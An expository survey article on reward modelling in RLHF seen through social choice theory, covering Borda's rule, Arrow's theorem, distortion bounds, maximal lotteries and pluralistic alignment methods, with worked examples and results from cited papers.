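RLHF pools many people's choices between pairs of answers. Pooling cancels out people's mistakes when they agree on what makes a good answer but sometimes misjudge it. When they want different things, pooling amounts to a vote, and the way developers fit the reward model determines the voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this rule.

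### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that someone prefers y to another answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

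log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

This loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer scores further above the chosen one.

The model fits a single set of scores to all the comparisons, as if one slightly erratic person had made every choice. Suppose 60% of comparisons between A and B favour A. Everyone may be unsure and lean slightly towards A, or 60% of people may firmly want A while 40% firmly want B. The loss is the same in both cases, so the fitted scores are the same.

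### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

The *Borda score* of an answer is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training in RLHF ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer any score. The equation behind this result goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

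The proof is short. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If one raises the score of y slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average, over all z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z). At the minimum this must be zero, so

average of p(y, z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. If each answer is also compared with itself and counted as a tie, both sides average over the same set of answers for every y. The right side is then a single increasing function of r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

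The fit has to match each answer's average win rate, but it can get the individual comparisons wrong. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 0.7. C wins 40% against A and none against B, an average of 0.2. B therefore comes first, although 60% prefer A to B. With A's score set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, and they predict the following:

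| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The next stage of RLHF magnifies the gap. The developer trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(s × r), where s measures how strongly training favours high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely and s is 1, the chatbot gives B 51% of the time and A 38%. If s is 10, it gives B 95% of the time.

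A small change in how the developer prepares the data reverses the result. Halpern and colleagues note that in many prominent deployments, developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and treat the minority's choices as noise. This amounts to a different voting rule, *Copeland's*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the chatbot learns to give A.

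### Evidence from trained reward models

Real reward models have limited data and cannot score every answer independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. Each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Up to 0.8, its utility equaled the number; above 0.8, its utility was either double the number or zero, with equal chances. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but at 0.8 the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to about 0.5, because alternatives above that point lose about half their comparisons with almost any other alternative. The learned scores followed the Borda score.

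They then fine-tuned language models as reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half of the data, people had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half the more harmless. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and on ordinary prompts where the model had to pick the response people had found more helpful.

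| Training comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Ordinary prompts where the more helpful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret the last row as the result of Borda-style pooling. A jailbroken response is often very "helpful", so it can win enough comparisons under one standard to make up for losing under the other. The numbers are consistent with that, but almost any way of mixing the two standards would give a result in between. The disagreement is between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, and the experiment stopped at the reward model without training a chatbot on it. Still, it shows that pooling conflicting judgements into one score affects the behaviour a real reward model would encourage.

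They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. Using the low end of the range lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, which scored 66.2% on ordinary prompts.

### Compromise or majority

B is arguably the right answer for the group. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. If each step down the ranking lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, from 2 to 1 to 0, the average utility is 1.4 for B, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for C. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. Avoiding what a large minority most dislikes seems a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

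Choosing A is also defensible because it is a *Condorcet winner*, an answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The 60% of people who prefer A could fairly ask why they got their second choice. Choosing answers for broad acceptability can also favor bland ones, since a vague answer offends few people while a distinctive one gets both strong support and strong opposition.

The majority's best argument is that B wins only because it easily beats C. Nobody ranks C first, and it is an option only because a language model happened to generate it. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%.

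Rankings alone don't determine whether A or B is the better choice. Suppose the 60% value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8. The average utility is then 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B. If every step down a ranking lowered utility by the same amount, B would have the higher average, but people's comparisons would be identical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that preference training applies the Borda rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

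### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can have every property one might want. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking. It asks four things of them:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
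- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Only a dictatorship meets all four, which means that one person's preferences always decide the group's, whatever the others want.

Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). A reward model's scores always form a ranking without cycles. In the ideal case, they also respect unanimity, and no single person dictates them. By the theorem, they must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. The role of C in the example shows how this happens.

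It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can align an AI system with a group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the usual lesson from decades of work on the theorem: to avoid dictators and vetoes, one has to weaken independence, and many reasonable rules then become available. Arrow's theorem is also about rankings. Someone who knows people's utilities on a common scale can maximise the sum, and whether A or B has the higher sum doesn't depend on C. (Gibbard's theorem, about people who misreport their preferences, is a separate problem.)

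Having many reasonable rules means having to choose one. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from these rankings. Borda's rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preference between each pair of alternatives. These preferences form a cycle, since 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and so puts B first.

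### Near-duplicate answers

An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can reword the same answer any number of ways. Suppose the developer adds B′, a paraphrase of B, to the comparisons, and the 23 people are evenly split over which version reads better. C does well against A but loses to B, and now it also loses to B′, so its average win rate falls from 54.3% to 50.7%. B ties with B′, so its average falls only from 52.2% to 51.4%. B therefore overtakes C, even though nobody's preferences among A, B and C have changed.

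Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this old objection to Borda into a requirement for reward models. If a new answer is similar enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score, and all other scores should hardly change. They proved that standard Bradley-Terry training fails this requirement even with perfect data.

Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. They place the answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each one by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

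For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), it gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, while the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues proved that training with these weights meets their requirement if people value similar answers similarly. Among the 23 people, C is first again if B and B′ share the weight that B would have had alone.

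They tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, a small neural network trained in the standard way gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art came first. The weighted method gave about the same scores both times.

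Procaccia and colleagues built this case to show the problem and say it is not evidence of how common the problem is. Real answers to such a prompt may not fall into such distinct types. The guarantee also depends on the measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in the space even though people will value them very differently.

### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

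If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda score, so an unrestricted reward model ranks it higher. But a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, and it uses one formula for all answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction alone can make the model fail to rank the unanimously preferred answer higher.

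They studied linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of numbers (its features) and score it by a weighted sum of those features. This corresponds to keeping a language model's internal representation of a text fixed and training only a final layer. Training can adjust the weights but cannot directly adjust the scores of individual answers.

Their proof uses six answers in two dimensions. Three of them, a, b and c, have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copies of a and b differ slightly in the first feature. The copy of c, called c′, might have the features (−0.01, 0.005). Now let 60% of people rank a above b above c, let 40% rank them the other way round, and let everyone prefer c′ to c. Both groups' preferences fit the linear form:

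| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Score of c | Score of c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Minority | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fitted model (approximate) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | −0.003 |

Both groups prefer c′ to c, but for different reasons. The majority values its second feature, while the minority dislikes the first feature, of which c′ has a little less. The comparisons among a, b and c dominate the loss because those answers lie far apart, and the best single fit to them puts a small positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second. That fit ranks c′ below c, and the comparison between c′ and c has too little effect on the loss to change it.

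The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and a wide family of other losses. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure also occurs with richer classes of reward model. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can also violate unanimity.

They found a linear rule that avoids the problem. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers only the answers that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Also, if a linear model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule adopts that ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the drawbacks of imposing these conditions.

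Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. In the example, the scores of c and c′ differ by only 0.003, which would hardly affect a chatbot. The linear model treats the representation as fixed, but developers often train it along with the final layer. Large groups are also rarely unanimous. The theorem matters mainly because unanimity is a minimal requirement for a voting rule, and every standard rule meets it when it can rank the candidates freely.

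### What comparisons hide

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may make the difference in whether they can afford college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

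Suppose 80% of users lose 0.05 in utility if the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 0.9. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, but if everyone chooses according to their preference, 80% will choose the answer that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from such choices, even with unlimited data. They also showed that standard training does recover the correct ranking if, roughly, people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer. This example doesn't meet that condition, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly may be dangerous.

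Inconsistent choices make the problem less severe. Suppose each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, so they choose y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The number η (eta) measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If η is 5, users who barely mind the mention of the grant choose almost at random, while those who need the grant nearly always choose the response that mentions it, and mentioning it wins 55% of comparisons. If η is 100, even a slight preference decides nearly every choice, and mentioning the grant wins only 21%.

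Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a method can lose because it lacks this information. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no average utility is lost, and 3 means some population would get only a third of the average utility it could have had.

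If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Standard reward learning, with no penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, has a distortion between roughly η and the square of this expression, which grows like η². The lower figure of η applies when η is large.

| η | How often people choose an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
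|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A population with η = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 91% get 0.04 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. The special answer therefore has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other. The 9% choose it almost every time, but the 91% choose nearly at random, with a slight lean against it that offsets the minority's strong preference. Every comparison comes out at 50%, so no method can identify the special answer from such data, however much there is. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always be wrong.

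The penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer that people like but the chatbot almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the two answers the chatbot can realistically give. The distortion grows exponentially with η.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot gave before training. Their version of RLHF also limits how extreme the scores can be. Without a mismatch, its distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. With a mismatch, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement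 of the first than as a rebuttal. The second paper's results suggest, as a practical precaution, collecting comparisons between answers that the chatbot itself would give.

All these bounds are for the worst case, and a typical population may lose much less. They also put everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes a particular way of comparing one person's gain with another's. They measure only average utility, so a method with a distortion of 1 could still neglect a minority.

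Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. For large η, another model on the leaderboard could be about η times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked model.

### Lotteries instead of scores

A reward model can't represent a majority cycle, since no three scores put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Maximal lotteries*, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965, avoid the problem by giving each answer a probability instead of a score. One lottery beats another if, when an answer is drawn at random from each and the two are put to a vote, its answer wins by a positive margin on average. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it.

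Among the 23 people, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Its average margin against A is zero, because B loses to A by one vote and C beats A by seven: 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. The lottery chooses answer C least often, although Borda ranks it first.

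Nash learning from human feedback, a method that Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to language models. A preference model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, instead of scoring each answer separately. The chatbot then trains against versions of itself to produce answers that people would choose over the other version's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In practice, training again penalises moving away from earlier behaviour.

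Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that, without the penalty, the policy with the best worst-case result in this contest is the maximal lottery. Kate Larson co-wrote both this paper and the *Nature* commentary on cooperative AI.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the method reaches the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, about η/2, with or without the penalty. The argument compares the method's policy with the one that has the highest average utility. The first wins at least half the votes against the second, because it doesn't lose on average to any policy. But for any two policies, the first one's share of the votes minus one half is at most

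η × (U₁ / 4 − ℓ × U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are their average utilities and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η. This bound holds because the curve σ lies between straight lines. Since the share is at least one half, U₂ can exceed U₁ by a factor of at most 1 / (4ℓ), which is the expression given above. The proof for Borda uses the same bound twice, and this is where the square comes from.

Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. They mix answers only to resolve cycles. When one answer beats all the others, they always choose it, so in the first example everyone would get A, including the 40% who rank it last. Even in a cycle, the probabilities don't reflect how many people want each answer. In the example with 23 people, B gets 7/11, or 64%, although only 39% rank it first. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer doesn't change how the probability divides among distinct answers, but adding a near-duplicate can,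 however similar it is.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the effect on subgroups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. In the worst-served of six overlapping groups, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, worse than the 1.12 from serving the four coffees at random. A method that adjusts the lottery to the groups each person belongs to reached 1.08.

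In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while role-playing as people of different ages and backgrounds. On the same measure, Nash learning scored 1.36, random answers 1.74 and the group-based method 1.07.

The simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite η. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, so the measured losses were far below the worst case. One reason may be that every policy, and the policy it was compared with, had to stay fairly close to the random policy. Neither test involved training a language model.

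### What a second comparison reveals

A developer may care about more than average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of utilities is higher for the first answer. For one person from each half, it is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3 for the second. If each person compares the answers once, the vote splits evenly. It would also split evenly if everyone were indifferent between them, so the developer cannot use the data to tell these cases apart.

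Two comparisons per person can help distinguish indifferent people from people with firm preferences. If each person answered the same question twice, independently, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time, while people with firm preferences would give the same answer twice. In practice, people may remember their first choice, so it is more useful to ask about different pairs and see which preferences go together. Halpern and colleagues describe two recent results for linear models. First, one comparison per person can't show which of two answers is better under a more egalitarian objective. Second, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is, and the developer can then maximise the sum, the product or any other social welfare function.

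The extra data help only if the method keeps track of who made which choice. Gölz and colleagues proved that even with two or more comparisons per person, the limit of about η/2 still applies to any rule that gives little probability to an answer that loses every majority contest. Borda and maximal lotteries are both such rules. In the population with the special answer, if the minority is slightly smaller, that answer narrowly loses every contest, and such a rule will almost never choose it. A method could find it only by detecting that the same few people choose it every time. Standard reward learning pools the comparisons and discards this information.

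## Keeping disagreement in the model instead of averaging it out

A single score cannot distinguish an answer everybody finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. Several methods preserve this distinction, but they usually need more data or more models.

### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. The rater's identity and the instructions she followed are hidden context if nobody records them. In the college chatbot example, the hidden context is family income.

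Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and answer a beats answer b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Training looks for the means and spreads that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps, which a bell curve blurs together.

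The data still contain only choices, so the spread must be estimated from how often an answer wins against different alternatives. Suppose an answer has a mean score of 1 and is compared with two others, which everyone scores at 0 and −1. If its σ is 1, it beats them 84% and 98% of the time. If its σ is 4, it beats them only 60% and 69% of the time. A win rate that rises only slowly as the alternatives get worse is a sign of disagreement.

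Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the disagreement in a dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. On Anthropic's comparisons, the bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together. The model had no label showing that the combined data mixed two sets of instructions.

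The distribution also makes it possible to rank answers cautiously, by the 1st percentile of each answer's scores instead of the mean. One jailbreak prompt asked for an encyclopaedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher mean than the refusal, but its scores were more spread out and its 1st percentile was lower. Across all the jailbreaks, cautious ranking reduced the share in which the harmful response scored higher from 30.5% to 20.3% for the bell-curve version, and from 32.1% to the 13.4% already mentioned for the other. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse when ranking by the mean than a model that gives each answer a single score, for which the share was 25.1%.

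Cautiously judging answers by the low end of their scores suits jailbreaks better than it suits the Pell Grant example. With the earlier numbers, mentioning the grant has the higher mean score, but leaving it out scores better at the low end because most users slightly dislike reading about it. The method also draws the scores of two answers, A and B, independently, so it can represent disagreement about each answer but not the fact that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

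### Three forms of pluralism

Even when a developer knows that people disagree about a question, the chatbot still has to respond to it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways in which a system can be *pluralistic*, meaning able to represent different values and perspectives. Suppose someone asks whether driverless taxis should be allowed to wait on residential streets overnight. In their city, 50% of people say no, 30% say yes if the city limits the number of cars, and 20% say yes without conditions.

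| Form of pluralism | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions in one reply, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable | Argues for allowing the taxis when a user asks for the view of a night-shift worker who relies on them |
| Distributional | Gives one position per conversation: "no" in 50% of them, a conditional "yes" in 30%, an unconditional "yes" in 20% |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide where the window ends, and if it is too wide, a fringe view appears equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. *Overton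 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present the range of reasonable answers. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their replies.

Steerable pluralism suits writing assistants and other tools that people want to customise. The developer must choose which perspectives to allow, and steering by a broad label such as nationality risks stereotyping.

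Distributional pluralism requires the system to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a population, for example to test survey questions before paying for a survey. It is less useful in customer support, where people expect the same answer every time. It can also conflict with the Overton form, since a chatbot that always sets out all three positions never gives just one of them.

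### Reward functions in the population's proportions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can supply any of the three forms. It replaces the single reward function with an *ensemble*, a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to 1.

The input is a list of prompts, each with two answers and the share of raters who preferred the first. Several people must rate each pair, but the developer need not record who they are or sort them into groups. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which discards the shares this method requires.

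The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, where 60% of people ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, two reward functions with those rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce every share exactly, which the single Bradley-Terry score could not do. In practice the match is approximate, and the error is the average of

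(share the ensemble predicts − actual share)².

A small ensemble can be accurate. Suppose we pick k people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers the first answer, the squared difference between the sample's share and p averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must do as well as the average, so some ensemble of k functions has a squared error of at most 1/(4k). However large the population is, 25 functions are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of ten percentage points.

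The argument proves that a good ensemble exists but gives no way to find it, because nobody can observe people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with all the shares known. They therefore build one step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the observed shares.
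2. Subtract the ensemble's predictions from the shares, and train another reward model on what is left.
3. Add it to the ensemble, and readjust all the weights to reduce the error.
4. Repeat until the error on separate data stops falling.

The output is a handful of reward functions, each with a weight. A developer can fine-tune a chatbot on each function, then show users all the chatbots' answers, let each user pick a chatbot, or choose one at random according to the weights.

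Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, all based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Raters per pair (average) | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

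The baseline was an ideal single reward function that always sides with the majority. When people split 60 to 40 on a pair, it predicts 100% for the majority choice and has an error of 0.4² = 0.16. On prompts kept out of training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this baseline on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

That baseline is easy to beat where opinion is closely divided. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights predict a 50% split for every pair, which is closer to the actual split than the baseline's 100% for the majority's choice whenever the majority is below 75%. The result on the Reddit summaries, where majorities were large, is therefore more impressive than the one on MultiPref. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have been a harder baseline to beat because it also predicts shares.

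The reward models in each ensemble ranked new answers differently, but the differences could be mild. Halpern and colleagues used each model to pick a reply from 100 candidates per prompt, and did not fine-tune a chatbot on each reward function. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the replies picked using the first five models trained on one dataset were all hedged and neutral, and varied in emphasis and length.

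Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can misrepresent a population. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. An ensemble trained on the first population could therefore end up with the second set of rankings, and a chatbot that sampled from it would give answer B half the time, although B is nobody's first choice in the first population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how many people put each answer first. Developers would have to ask people to rank longer lists or pick a favourite from them to find that out.

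A calibrated ensemble may also contain a reward function with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove the functions that disagree most with the rest, with a limited loss of calibration. This protects users from bizarre answers, but a function that represents a small minority with unusual preferences may also look like an outlier.

### Models for groups and for individuals

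If the developer does know who made each choice, they can more directly train a separate reward model for each group. The groups may be demographic, or an algorithm may find them by clustering people who make similar choices. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that one person's preferences change with the context. Small groups provide too little training data, and large ones hide disagreement among their members.

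A system that models each group separately also needs a rule for combining the models. *Group-robust* objectives protect the worst-off group. For example, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the policy that maximises the lowest group utility. Suppose again that a group's first, second and third choices give it utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If the chatbot always gives B, the 60% get 1 and the 40% get 2, so the majority is worst off. If it gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, both groups average 4/3, and no policy has a higher minimum.

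This calculation does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If the smaller group made up 1% of the population, the policy would be the same, and average utility would be 1.33 instead of the 1.98 from always giving A. How far a developer should go to protect the worst-off group is a question of values. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of social welfare functions with one parameter for aversion to inequality, which runs from the average, through the product, to the minimum. In the 60–40 example, the share of answer A is 0 under the average, 20% under the product and 33% under the minimum. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that group-robust methods reduce dominance by one group but depend strongly on the welfare function the developer chooses.

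Giving each user their own reward model avoids the need to sort users into groups. Few users make enough comparisons to train a whole model, so developers typically train one shared model along with a short numerical description of each person. This works only as far as the description captures how people's preferences differ, and a new user has not yet made any comparisons from which to learn one.

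### How strongly people prefer an answer

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models variation in the strength of preferences. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO predicts that people choose answer y over answer z with probability σ(β × d), where d measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards y over z. The number β sets how sharply choices respond to d, and in standard DPO it is the same for every comparison. MixDPO learns a distribution of values for β and averages the prediction over it, so some choices can be firm and others nearly random.

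Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma, on small language models. For each dataset, GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers to 425 test prompts with the answers the same model gave before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
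| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The largest gains came on PRISM, which has more than 1,500 raters, and Community Alignment. The prompts in both datasets bring out differences in values. On Anthropic's data, however, the gamma version did much worse than DPO.

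A win rate from a single judge can't show whether different people are better served. The raters' own choices are more relevant evidence. On PRISM, MixDPO with Pythia gave a wider margin than DPO in favour of the answers raters had chosen, including when every demographic subgroup counted equally. But because β is always positive, the model can represent only differences in how firmly people prefer an answer, and not in which answer they prefer. If 60% firmly want one answer and 40% firmly want the other, MixDPO has to treat the 40% as indecisive supporters of the majority's answer. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. MixDPO therefore only partly addresses the Pell Grant problem of weak and strong preferences, in which the two groups want opposite things.

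### How training narrows a model's answers

A language model starts out with something close to distributional pluralism. Its first training stage rewards it for predicting text, so if 60% of the relevant passages take one side of a question and 40% the other, the best prediction gives the two sides those same probabilities. Later training can undo this, even if people's preferences also split 60 to 40 and the reward model fits them perfectly. By the formula for RLHF in the previous section, with s = 1, the odds of the majority's answer go from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. With s = 10 they reach 1.5¹¹, or 99%. The chatbot then almost never gives the answer that 40% of people prefer, which is called *preference collapse*.

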